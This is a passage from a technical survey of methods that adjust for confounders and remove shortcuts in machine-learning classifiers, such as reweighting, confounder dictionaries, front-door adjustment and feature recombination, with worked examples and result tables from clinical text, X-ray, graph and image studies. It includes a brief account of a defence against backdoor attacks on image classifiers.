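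The benefit depended on the direction of the shift. When α rose, so that more of the positives came from MIMIC, adjustment eventually improved AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.04 for a classifier that used the presence of individual words, and by 0.04 to 0.06 for one that used Sentence-BERT, a small pretrained network that turns a passage into a vector of 384 numbers. When α fell below its training value, the unadjusted classifiers were better by 0.01 to 0.02. The worked example showed the same kind of loss in performance from adjustment. A lower α makes the link between Washington and drug abuse even stronger than in training, so a classifier gains by recognising Washington's notes.

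Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, asked whether larger pretrained models make adjustment unnecessary. They fed representations from Llama 2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to a logistic regression. A second dataset combined hate speech from an annotation project with posts from a white supremacist forum. They measured robustness as the slope of a line fitted to AUPRC against the logarithm of α in the test set. A slope of 0 means that the shift has no effect. The table gives slopes for training data with α = 0.33, where 48% of the clinical passages and 44% of the hate speech examples were positive.

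| Text representation | Clinical notes, unadjusted | Clinical notes, adjusted | Hate speech, unadjusted | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual words | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

Without adjustment, the largest model was no more robust than a classifier using individual words. Adjustment nearly eliminated the slope for individual words in both datasets but only halved it for the largest Llama model on hate speech. However, individual words had a lower AUPRC on hate speech, so the classifier with the flattest slope did not perform best. Ding and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may not suit representations in which each number depends on the whole passage. They also used v = 10 throughout,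 although the best value may depend on the length of the vector, and they did not fine-tune the language models.

### Subtracting the confounder from a learned representation

It is also possible to remove the confounder's influence after training. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, starts from an ordinary trained network and treats each number Xⱼ in its representation as a sum:

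Xⱼ = μⱼ + aⱼY + bⱼC + noise

Here Y is the label and C is the confounder. A linear regression on the training set estimates aⱼ and bⱼ. The analyst then subtracts bⱼC from every training and test example and fits a new final layer to the result. Linear regression is reasonable because the network's final layer is linear, so an accurate network's representation should be roughly linearly related to the label.

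The regression has to include the label. Suppose one number in the representation records whether the symptom word is present in the two-hospital example. Its average is 0.62 at hospital 1 and 0.38 at hospital 0, only because more patients at hospital 1 are sick. A regression on hospital alone would give b = 0.24, and subtracting it would remove evidence of disease. If the regression includes the label, b is 0 and the number doesn't change.

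Chaibub Neto tested the method on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. The colour, red or green, matched the label in 98% of training images and in 10% to 98% of test images, depending on the test set. The unadjusted network became steadily less accurate as the match weakened. The adjusted network remained accurate at every level, though it was less accurate than the unadjusted one when the test set had the same match as the training set. Under the stronger shifts, balancing the training data gave results between the two. Chaibub Neto argues that balancing, unlike subtraction, does not remove the colour from the test representations. The balanced set was also weak because it relied on 24 rotated copies of each rare image.

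The method requires the value of C for every new input, unlike Landeiro and Culotta's. It also assumes that the way the label and confounder produce the image stays the same, and that the confounder's effect is linear. Chaibub Neto proposes checking the linearity assumption by testing whether the adjusted predictions are uncorrelated with the confounder among test examples with the same label. They were uncorrelated in the digit experiment, but a non-linear dependence could remain.

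Results on brain scans were less encouraging. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (2017) used data from ADNI, an Alzheimer's disease study, and chose training samples in which cognitive test scores differed between men and women. Removing the confounder's effect from the images slightly improved one error measure and slightly worsened another. Weighting the examples balanced the samples better but did not improve accuracy. A model that received both the images and the confounders as inputs did much worse than all the others, so adding Z to the inputs does not replace a full adjustment.

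### Reweighting with an independence penalty

Reweighting needs no record of the confounder in new data, but a few heavily weighted examples can make the result unstable. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, therefore combine it with a penalty. Their method uses a label V for the shortcut itself, such as the background of a photograph, and minimises

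Σᵢ uᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α · MMD²

where uᵢ is the same weight as before, with V in place of Z, and α now sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between the weighted distributions of the representation for examples with and without the shortcut. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In an anti-causal task, an overall penalty conflicts with accuracy unless the weights are used to make the label and the shortcut independent. The penalty also reduces the amount of data needed. For a linear classifier, let Δ be the difference between the average inputs with and without the shortcut. Makar and colleagues proved that if the MMD is at most τ, the component of the classifier's weight vector along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. This limit gives the classifier fewer ways to fit noise, and it helps most when the shortcut takes up much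 of the input, as a background does. Consistent with this, the penalty improved bird classification even when bird and background were unrelated in the training data.

A second experiment used chest X-rays. Makar and colleagues left out most of the healthy women, so that 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

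| Training method | Sex still predicts pneumonia | Sex no longer predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Overall penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Within-label penalty, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and overall penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best under the shift and lost almost nothing without it. The within-label penalty is also correct for this graph, but it compares small groups within each training batch, which probably made it harder to estimate. Ordinary training did badly even where sex still predicted the disease, so reliance on the shortcut cannot be its only problem. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the standard error for ordinary training was more than 0.06.

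The penalty can overfit, because a network may match the two distributions on the training examples but not on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore first discard any model whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest.

### How simple balancing compares with later methods

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 training methods on text from two sources. One source had about four times the positive rate of the other in training, and the ratio was reversed in testing. The three tasks were detecting drug abuse in the clinical passages described above, predicting deaths in hospital from MIMIC notes, and detecting hate speech. Each method had 16 random searches for good settings and five final runs.

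Average worst-group accuracy was 57% with ordinary training, 65% after discarding examples to balance source and label, and 64% after repeating the rarer examples instead. No other method exceeded 62%. Invariant risk minimisation reached 59%, and DualFilter, a 2025 method, reached 58%. DualFilter finds which of a network's weights change most when it learns the task and which change most when it learns the source, then sets some weights to zero. Balancing helped on all three tasks, although worst-group accuracy for predicting deaths was still below 50%.

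The toolkit includes a version of backdoor adjustment for neural networks, which replaces the two extra inputs with a learned vector for each source. The main comparison doesn't include this version, so it remains unclear how adjustment compares with balancing in a fully trained network. Tan and colleagues still recommend trying the neural network version, along with DAPPER, a 2025 method, when a model proves sensitive to shifts.

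### Missing combinations and large weights

Reweighting requires *overlap*, meaning that every combination of label and confounder occurs in the training data. A missing combination would need an infinite weight, and there would be no example to apply it to. Landeiro and Culotta had this problem when predicting the party of Canadian members of parliament from their speeches. In the training data, from the 36th Parliament, every Liberal belonged to the governing party and every Conservative to the opposition. By the 39th Parliament, the Conservatives governed. The older speeches alone are not enough to separate words that mark a Liberal from words that mark a member of the governing party.

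Landeiro and Culotta gradually added speakers from the 39th Parliament to the training data. With five of these speakers, balancing the data by discarding examples was 5 to 15 points more accurate than the other methods, even though it removed most of the older data. Adjustment became more accurate than balancing once there were 58 speakers.

If some combinations are present but rare, the result is noisy. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many equally weighted examples would give the same precision, by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. In the two-hospital example, 1,000 weighted notes give the precision of 640 equally weighted ones. If the disease rates were 1% and 99% instead, only ten notes in 1,000 would go against the pattern. Each would have a weight of 50, so together they would carry half the total weight, and the whole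 set would give the precision of about 40 equally weighted notes. Discarding notes to balance the data would leave 400 in the first case and 20 in the second.

These figures favour weighting, but discarding can work better for large networks. In earlier experiments that Tan and colleagues review, discarding common examples reduced errors in rare groups when a network was large enough to fit all its training data, while giving more weight to rare examples did not. If a network already classifies the ten rare notes correctly, it learns little more from them when their weight is increased.

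Summing out Z has the stricter requirement that each input occur with every value of Z. When Z is the source, long notes and photographs rarely meet it, because they usually contain enough clues to identify where they came from. Logistic regression can still estimate the missing combinations by assuming that each source adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the input. A flexible network doesn't assume this, so it can infer the source from the text and ignore the value of Z it is given. Summing out Z then doesn't change its predictions.

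### Errors in the recorded confounder

Adjustment removes only the confounding that the recorded variable captures. Landeiro and Culotta tested this on the Twitter data by switching the recorded gender of randomly chosen users. With no added errors, adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82 when the link between gender and city was weaker in the test data than in the training data. Most of the gain disappeared as they added more errors. The original gender labels were also imperfect, since they had inferred them from first names.

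Even a small error rate in the recorded confounder can leave much of the confounding in place. Suppose that 5% of notes in the two-hospital example, chosen at random, are labelled with the wrong hospital, and the analyst uses these labels to compute the weights. In the weighted data, the true disease rates at the two hospitals are 42% and 58% instead of 50% each, so about a quarter of the original gap remains. With 20% of notes mislabelled, the rates are 28% and 72%, and nearly three quarters of the gap remains. The analyst would not notice, because the weighted rates calculated from the faulty labels are equal.

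### Several confounders at once

Each additional confounder multiplies the number of combinations of label and confounder values the data must contain. A binary label with one binary confounder has four combinations, and with ten binary confounders it has 2,048. Summing out the confounders also requires their joint distribution. Landeiro and Culotta suggest estimating it by counting combinations when there are enough examples, and otherwise treating the confounders as independent or modelling only the links between pairs. The penalty of Makar and colleagues compares two groups at a time, so a shortcut with ten values needs 45 comparisons. Tan and colleagues describe confounders with many rare values, such as uncommon illnesses, as a major obstacle for balancing. They describe continuous confounders, such as pollution levels, as an open problem.

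Including a variable that hardly affects the input can also reduce accuracy. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive while adjusting for pairs of variables. Adjusting for the type of business and its location improved the F1 score by up to 15% under large shifts and never reduced it by more than 2%. Adjusting for the type of business and the reviewer's gender improved the score by up to 20% when the link between business type and rating changed, but slightly reduced it when only the link between gender and rating changed.

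In a linear model, the bias from leaving out a confounder is the product of how strongly the confounder is related to the label and how strongly it is related to the input. Men and women wrote such similar reviews that a classifier trained to predict gender from the text had an F1 score of only 0.64. Gender was therefore only weakly related to the input, and adding it mainly gave the model another way to overfit. Training a classifier to predict each candidate confounder from the input takes little compute and can identify such weakly related variables before any adjustment.

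## Adjusting when the confounder was not recorded

Many deep-learning papers apply the adjustment formula to datasets that don't record the confounder. They replace the missing Z with a set of vectors, often called a *confounder dictionary*, computed from the training data.

Two papers from 2020 helped shape later approaches. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (2020) trained a network to learn how objects relate to each other, and used other objects as the confounder's values. The paper concedes that some confounders are unobserved, but argues that objects can stand in for these confounders because the objects are their effects. For example, a toaster and a refrigerator both suggest a kitchen. *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (2020) studied classifiers that learn new classes from a handful of images, and treated the knowledge acquired in pre-training as the confounder. It notes that dividing this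 knowledge into separate values is "not trivial" when a third party trained the network and the data are unavailable. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) rejects backdoor adjustment for its own problem because pre-training datasets are often too large to access and divide.

### The usual recipe

*Instance causal multiple instance learning for whole slide image classification* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2026) applies the recipe to microscope slides of tissue. The system, ICMIL, cuts each slide into patches, and a pre-trained network turns each patch into 1,024 numbers. An attention mechanism then combines these numbers into one vector for the slide, giving some patches more weight than others. Staining is one of the suspected confounders. If most tumour slides are purple and most healthy ones pink, the network may learn the colour. ICMIL has no record of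 the staining or the scanner.

1. It groups the patch features from all training slides into 16 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that places each point with its nearest cluster centre. The 16 centres are the stand-ins for Z.
2. It gives every stand-in the same prior probability, 1/16.
3. For each patch, it multiplies each stand-in by an attention weight, which is larger when the stand-in resembles the patch.
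4. It averages the 16 results, appends the average to the patch's own features and makes a single prediction. The adjustment formula would require 16 predictions.

Other papers vary these steps. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Causal ECGNet*, classify electrocardiograms, using the average features of each diagnosis as stand-ins for the confounder. *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) deals with questions about images and fills its dictionary with correct answers chosen at random from the training set. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TAPB*, predict whether a drug interacts with a protein. They cluster protein features, use each cluster's share of the training data as its prior, and average predictions instead of features.

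### Averaging inside the softmax

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called the softmax. The adjustment formula averages the probabilities, whereas the usual recipe averages the stand-ins and applies the softmax once:

Σ_z P(z) softmax(g(x, z)) ≈ softmax(g(x, Σ_z P(z) z))

The network g computes the scores. Wang and colleagues use the normalised weighted geometric mean to justify the replacement. This takes a geometric mean of the probabilities instead of an arithmetic mean and rescales the result to sum to 1, which is the same as applying the softmax to the average score. Moving the average inside g as well is exact only if g is linear in z.

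In the example of clinical notes from two hospitals, averaging the probabilities 0.90 and 0.37 gave 0.64. Averaging the corresponding scores, or log-odds, of 2.23 and −0.54 gives 0.85, which converts to a probability of 0.70. The difference can be much larger when one prediction is extreme. Suppose 70% of patients attend a hospital for which the model predicts a 75% chance of disease, and the rest attend one for which it predicts 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 53%, while averaging the scores gives 21%. With a cut-off of 50%, the two calculations lead to opposite diagnoses.

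A more basic problem is that averaging the stand-ins with fixed weights P(z) gives the same vector for every input. Appending that vector before a linear layer only shifts the layer's output by a constant, which its bias term could already do. ICMIL and Causal ECGNet avoid this because their attention weights depend on the input. But attention gives more weight to stand-ins that resemble the input, so the weights become something like P(z | X), which the adjustment formula replaces with P(z). In ICMIL, the uniform prior only divides the result by 16. Feature recombination can be understood as pairing each input with randomly drawn stand-ins during training, which would keep the weights independent of the input.

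Lin and colleagues average the outputs, so they do not need the softmax approximation, and they call their adjustment theoretically exact. However, each protein belongs to a single cluster, so the data contain no examples of the same protein in another cluster. Training compares only the averaged prediction with the label, so the individual terms need not equal P(Y | drug, protein, cluster). Landeiro and Culotta's original method was robust because it trained with each example's own value of Z, which a dictionary does not provide.

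### What the stand-ins may miss or remove

The formula gives a causal effect only if the stand-ins block every backdoor path. The data used to build the dictionary cannot establish this, because the same inputs and labels could arise with or without another confounder. K-means also favours patterns that account for much of the variation in the features, so it may miss a faint scanner artefact.

A cluster can also contain the evidence that the classifier needs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 16 centres may represent tissue structures related to disease. Suppose the stand-in in the two-hospital example were the symptom word itself, which appears in half the notes. The chance of disease is 0.70 with the word and 0.30 without it, so averaging over the stand-in would give every patient a score of 0.50. This problem is hard to avoid with class averages, because the average features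 of a diagnosis include the signs of that diagnosis.

The causal graphs in these papers can also be misleading. In ICMIL's graph, the confounder directly affects both the patch features and the vector for the whole slide. But a trained network computes the slide vector from the patches alone, so a confounder such as staining can affect it only through them, and there is no backdoor path to block. The confounding is between the patches and the diagnosis, which the graph leaves out.

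### The dispute over the deconfounder

Statisticians have debated more carefully whether a hidden confounder can be reconstructed. Wang and Blei (2019), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, considered settings with many causes and one outcome, such as the actors in a film and its revenue. Genre may affect both who appears in the film and how much it earns. Their method, the *deconfounder*, fits a model in which a hidden variable explains the correlations between the causes, then estimates this variable for each film and adjusts for it. They argue that any remaining confounder shared by several causes would leave those causes correlated, so the model would not fit. The method has to assume that no confounder affects only one cause, because such a confounder would not produce these correlations.

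D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that this is not enough in general. A linear model with hidden variable U and causes A₁ to Aₘ illustrates the problem:

Aⱼ = αⱼU + noise

Y = Σⱼ βⱼAⱼ + γU + noise

Even if the correlations between the causes determine every αⱼ, the covariances of the m causes with Y give only m equations for m + 1 unknowns (γ and the m effects βⱼ). The variance of Y adds one equation but also one unknown, the size of its noise. Many combinations of effects and confounding therefore fit the data equally well.

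Having more causes makes it easier to estimate U, but it can make the causes' effects harder to separate. If the cast determines the genre, no two films have the same cast and different genres, so comparing films can't separate the effects of cast and genre. D'Amour proved that the effects are not identifiable without further assumptions. He recommended using proxy variables, measured variables that carry information about the confounder, or calculating how the answer would change with the strength of the hidden confounding.

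Wang and Blei argued in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) that a later set of counterexamples violated the method's assumptions. One assumption is that the causes determine the hidden variable. Estimating the effects of all the causes also requires restrictions on how the hidden variable and the causes combine to produce the outcome. In *A Proxy Variable View of Shared Confounding* (2021), they instead used some of the causes as proxies to identify the effects of the others.

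The defence of the deconfounder therefore depends on assumptions that need support from outside the data. Clustering a network's features resembles the deconfounder's first step, but the papers on dictionaries do not test whether the clusters explain the correlations between features, or establish the further conditions the deconfounder needs. Proxy methods are also difficult to use with large networks. Lin and colleagues tried one, but their estimates of the distribution were unreliable and the matrix inversion was numerically unstable.

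### When pre-trained features allow valid adjustment

Features from a pre-trained network can support a valid adjustment when the image contains the confounder and the treatment is something else. An X-ray shows how severe a fracture is, for example, and severity affects both the choice of surgery and the patient's recovery. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, asked when the features Z = φ(W) can replace the image W in estimating the effect of a treatment T on an outcome Y. They assume that adjusting for the full image would be enough. The features must then satisfy

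E[E[Y | T = t, Z]] = E[E[Y | T = t, W]]

for both values of t. This condition, called P-validity, allows the features to discard parts of the image as long as the adjusted average stays the same. Patients with any given features must also have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.

Schulte and colleagues use double machine learning, which fits one model of the outcome and another of the chance of treatment, then combines them so that the error in the estimated effect depends mainly on the product of the two models' errors. For confidence intervals to be valid, both models' errors must also shrink quickly enough as the sample grows. Their theorem describes each function being estimated as a composition of simpler functions, each with p inputs and smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The smallest ratio s/p in the outcome model times the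 smallest in the treatment model must exceed 1/4, which holds if p is less than 2s for every component.

The choice of model matters because the individual numbers in a representation have no fixed meaning. A network can rotate its representation and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing its output. The lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, assumes that only a few of the numbers matter, which is therefore hard to justify. Random forests have a similar weakness because they split the data on one number at a time.

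Schulte and colleagues tested adjustment for an unrecorded confounder on 50,000 film reviews and 5,863 chest X-rays, using simulated treatments and outcomes. The confounder was the review's sentiment or the presence of pneumonia. Double machine learning gave unbiased estimates with ordinary linear models but strongly biased ones with the lasso or random forests. In a test on 500 X-rays, pre-trained features gave unbiased estimates, but networks trained from scratch did not. The conditions were favourable because the X-ray features came from a network pre-trained on other chest X-rays.

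The result does not justify a confounder dictionary. In image classification, the image serves as the treatment, and its features are a fixed function of the image. The same image never occurs with different values of Z, which violates the requirement that every treatment be possible at every value of Z.

### Predicting the missing confounder

If the confounder is known but missing from the main dataset, a classifier trained on other data can predict it. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) does this for gender in its Twitter location task. Predicted genders can be checked against known ones, unlike the contents of a dictionary.

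Like errors in a recorded confounder, errors in the predictions make adjustment less effective, because they weaken the observed correlation r′ between the confounder and the label. Landeiro and Culotta estimate the true correlation r as

r = r′ √(1 + Vₑ/V_z)

where Vₑ is the variance of the classifier's errors and V_z is the variance of the true confounder. They estimate Vₑ by cross-validation and obtain V_z by subtracting it from the variance of the predictions. In the two-hospital example, the correlation between hospital and disease is 0.6. If a classifier gets the hospital wrong for a random 20% of notes, the observed correlation drops to 0.36. The error variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the variance of the predictions is 0.25, which leaves 0.09 for V_z. The correction factor is then 1.67, which restores the correlation to 0.6.

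The next step, *correlation matching*, changes individual predictions to bring their correlation with the label closer to the estimate, while keeping, where possible, the predictions to which the classifier assigns high probability. The simpler alternative is to discard users whose predicted gender is uncertain. This also brings the correlation closer to its true value, but at a confidence threshold of 0.9 it removes about half the training data.

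The table gives the standard deviation of the location classifier's F1 score across different shifts between training and test data. Lower values mean greater robustness.

| F1 of the gender classifier | Uncorrected predictions | Uncertain users discarded | Correlation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
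| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |

With the best gender classifier, correlation matching improved the F1 score for location by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts and performed almost as well as adjusting for recorded gender. When the classifier's F1 score for gender was below about 0.65, correlation matching did worse than using the uncorrected predictions. In a second task, predicting whether users smoked, it scored about five points lower than the other methods when there was no shift.

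The correction also assumes that the gender classifier's errors are unrelated to the label. If the classifier made more mistakes about New Yorkers than about people in Los Angeles, the estimated correlation could be wrong, and correlation matching would then alter predictions to fit the wrong estimate.

### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment does not require measuring the confounder. It relies on a *mediator*, a variable Z through which X affects Y. The usual example supposes that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that a hidden gene affects both smoking and cancer but not tar directly. The method estimates the effect of smoking on tar, then the effect of tar on cancer while adjusting for smoking, and combines the two:

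P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(Y | z, x′) P(x′)

Front-door adjustment requires that all of X's effect on Y pass through Z, that no open backdoor path connect X and Z, and that X block every backdoor path between Z and Y.

Yang, Zhang and Cai (2020), in *Deconfounded Image Captioning*, use the method because they regard the unavailable pre-training data as the confounder. Their mediator is a set of short facts, such as "apple is red", that the system retrieves from a common-sense knowledge database to fit the image. On a standard measure of agreement with human captions, the method raised one model's score from 126.4 to 129.5 and another's from 128.7 to 130.7. But the people who wrote the captions looked at the images, not the retrieved facts, so the image affects the caption outside the mediator, which violates the first condition.

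Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, use the network's own intermediate features h(X) as the mediator. They argue that these features satisfy the conditions because the whole prediction passes through them. The features do determine the prediction, but they do not cause the label. The formula also needs P(Y | z, x′) for the features z of one image paired with every other image x′. Each image has only one value of h(x), so most of these pairs can never occur. The paper checks only that an image can occur with its own features.

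CICF, the method Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed, takes a trial training step on a sample of images and then updates the network to reduce its loss after that step. They chose this over appending the features of other images because a network could learn to ignore those features, which is also a concern for dictionaries. On PACS, which tests a classifier on a style of image absent from its training data, CICF raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 81.9%. MAML, an earlier method that also uses trial steps, reached 79.6%. On a set of digit datasets, both methods raised accuracy from 73.7% to 76.5%. The trial steps could explain CICF's improvements without the front-door argument.

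### An attacker's trigger as a confounder

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some training images and gives those images a label they choose. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats the attack as a confounder because it affects both the image and the label. The defender does not know which images are poisoned, so they cannot sum over the confounder.

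The defence first trains one network to pick up the trigger, which networks usually learn quickly. It then trains a second network with a penalty on the information the two representations share, and gives more weight to examples the first network classifies poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the success of six types of attack while keeping accuracy high on clean images. The approach depends on the first network learning the trigger and little else. If it also learns what ordinary objects look like, the penalty makes the second network less likely to use that information.

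### Separating adjustment from added capacity

A confounder dictionary usually comes with new trainable layers, which may improve accuracy whatever the dictionary contains. One control is to replace the dictionary's entries with the same number of random vectors, matched in length and scale, and retrain the network. If accuracy stays the same, the dictionary's contents did not produce the gain. Another control keeps the dictionary and its layers but removes the averaging.

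Li and colleagues report neither control. Adding ICMIL to an existing method raised accuracy from 90.4% to 94.0% on breast cancer slides and from 90.6% to 91.7% on lung cancer slides. They varied the number of stand-ins and tried appending, adding and subtracting them. All three methods helped, which suggests the exact form of the adjustment matters little.

Li and colleagues' test of colour normalisation, which makes staining more uniform, also raises doubts about ICMIL. On the breast cancer slides, normalisation left the existing method's score almost unchanged at 90.5% but reduced ICMIL's from 94.0% to 91.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that normalisation may remove subtle signs of disease. Alternatively, ICMIL may have relied more on colour, the suspected confounder, than the method it was meant to correct did.

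In the ablations of Causal ECGNet, the causal module raised the AUC for heart rhythm from 80.2% to 91.2%. A non-causal module that only added filters of different lengths raised it to 91.7% on its own, and the two together reached 97.0%. Testing the causal module with a random dictionary would help show whether its gain came from the adjustment or from the extra layers.

TAPB comes closest to separating the effect of the adjustment from that of the dictionary module. Lin and colleagues tested each alone and then both together. The two performed similarly alone, and only the combination brought a substantial gain, most clearly on Davis, one of their drug-interaction datasets. This is evidence that the layers processing the dictionary do not explain the gain by themselves. However, none of the seven versions they tested used a random dictionary, so the gain could still come from averaging several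 predictions, whatever the dictionary's clusters represent.

Accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data is also weak evidence that a method removed a confounder, since a successful adjustment often lowers this accuracy slightly. ICMIL and Causal ECGNet were tested only on such data. TAPB was also tested on drugs and proteins absent from its training data, where its AUROC on the BindingDB dataset was 7.5% higher than that of an earlier model, DrugBAN. When the test proteins largely overlapped with the training proteins, so that memorising each protein's usual label helped, TAPB scored 0.2% lower than DrugBAN. We would expect this pattern if TAPB had removed a shortcut, but TAPB also randomly deletes 70% of each protein's features during training. Applying this deletion without any dictionary to another model, TransformerCPI, improved its AUROC by nearly 10% on new drugs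 and proteins.

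## Recombining features across examples

Feature recombination changes the training examples, whereas a confounder dictionary adds averaged stand-ins for the confounder to the network. It joins the presumed causal part of one example to the shortcut part of another and keeps the first example's label. Researchers have done this with images, molecules, video clips and language models' responses to different prompts.

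### What re-pairing does to a correlation

Suppose a shortcut agrees with a balanced binary label in 90% of training examples, and a network has split each example into a causal vector c and a shortcut vector s. If we keep each c with its label but randomly shuffle the s vectors among the examples, the shortcut agrees with the label only 50% of the time, so s no longer helps the network predict the label.

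But the causal vector may also hold a copy of the shortcut. The copy stays with c and its label during the shuffle, so it still agrees with the label in 90% of examples. The network can use the copy as it used the original, so the shuffle achieves nothing. If the agreement later drops to 10%, a network that relies on the copy will be right 10% of the time.

When the split is right, re-pairing avoids the false links that balancing can create. In the invented set of 1,200 reviews, discarding examples until tone and votes were unrelated created a false link between tone and detail. If we instead shuffle only the tones, detail stays unrelated to tone, and 75% of detailed reviews and 25% of brief ones are helpful whatever the tone. Shuffling works in both causal and anti-causal tasks because it doesn't change how often each c occurs with each label.

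### The steps of Causal Attention Learning

In *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021) developed Causal Attention Learning (CAL), a version for data that consist of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Suppose a network is trained to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. A nitrogen dioxide group is a real cause, but if most mutagenic molecules in the data also contain carbon rings, the network may look for the rings instead.

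1. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node from the node and its neighbours. Two small networks then give every node and link a causal score and a shortcut score that sum to 1. An atom with a causal score of 0.9 enters the causal part with a weight of 0.9 and the shortcut part with a weight of 0.1.
2. Separate layers turn the two weighted graphs into a causal vector c and a shortcut vector s.
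3. The causal vector must predict the label: L_sup = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | cᵢ).
4. The shortcut vector must give every class the same probability: L_unif = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(uniform ‖ p(· | sᵢ)). KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match.
5. The causal vector must still predict its label after the addition of shortcut vectors from other graphs: L_caus = −(1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(yᵢ | cᵢ + sⱼ), where m is the number of shortcut vectors.

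Training minimises L_sup + λ₁L_unif + λ₂L_caus. In practice, the method shuffles the shortcut vectors within each batch of 128 graphs, so each causal vector is paired with one random shortcut vector at a time. Predictions for new graphs use only the causal part. Sui and colleagues recombine vectors because editing the molecules could break chemical rules, such as how many bonds an atom can form.

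### Random pairing and the adjustment formula

Sui and colleagues derive the third loss from backdoor adjustment, with the shortcut in the role of Z. Over many batches, each causal vector meets a given shortcut about as often as that shortcut occurs in the training data. Its average loss is therefore

Σ_s P(s) [−log p(y | c + s)]

The loss weights each s by P(s), as the adjustment formula does, rather than by P(s | c). However, it averages log probabilities, whereas the formula averages the probabilities themselves. Because −log is convex, the average loss is at least −log Σ_s P(s) p(y | c + s), the loss of the adjusted prediction. Reducing the average loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the adjusted prediction.

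However, recombination and the adjustment formula use different labels. The formula uses P(Y | c, s), which comes from real examples with both features, while recombination gives each pair the label that came with c. The best prediction on recombined data is therefore P(Y | c) for every s. The two approaches agree if the shortcut adds no information about the label once c is known. In the example of clinical notes from two hospitals, where c is the symptom word and s is the style word, recombination gives a patient whose note has the symptom word a 0.70 chance of disease, the same as reweighting, while averaging over the style word gives 0.66.

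### Results on graphs

Sui and colleagues built 8,000 graphs by attaching one of four small shapes (a house, cycle, grid or diamond) to a larger structure, either a tree or a random network. The task was to name the shape. In one training set, 90% of houses and 10% of the other shapes were attached to trees. Another training set reversed these proportions. In the test set, shape and structure were unrelated. The table shows test accuracy for three standard graph networks.

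| Network | 10% of houses on trees | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.9% | 90.9% | 86.0% |
| GCN with CAL | 89.4% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| GIN | 87.5% | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| GIN with CAL | 93.2% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| GAT | 84.6% | 92.7% | 87.6% |
| GAT with CAL | 92.4% | 96.7% | 92.6% |

CAL raised GIN's accuracy by almost six points when the training data contained a shortcut, and hardly changed it otherwise. With GCN, accuracy rose by four points even without a shortcut, so over half of the seven-point gain in the last column may have another cause, such as the extra layers. The errors are more direct evidence, because GCN often mistook other shapes on trees for houses and did so much less often with CAL.

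One ablation also separates the effect of recombination from that of added capacity. When Sui and colleagues added each causal vector to the shortcut vector of its own graph, accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above the plain network's. This version has the same layers as the full model, so random pairing must account for much of the gain.

The results on existing datasets are less informative. On six sets of molecules, proteins and social networks, CAL improved average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points, while the standard deviation across test folds ranged from 1.3 to 8.8 points. The test data also came from the same source as the training data.

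### Swapping vectors between images

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, recombine images in a similar way but identify the shortcut differently. They train two encoders, each with its own classifier. The first, the bias encoder, uses a loss that gives more weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, which reinforces whatever it learned first. If that was the shortcut, the bias classifier will do badly on the few examples that contradict it. The second encoder concentrates on those examples by giving each one the weight

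W = loss_b / (loss_b + loss_i)

where loss_b is the bias classifier's loss and loss_i is the main classifier's.

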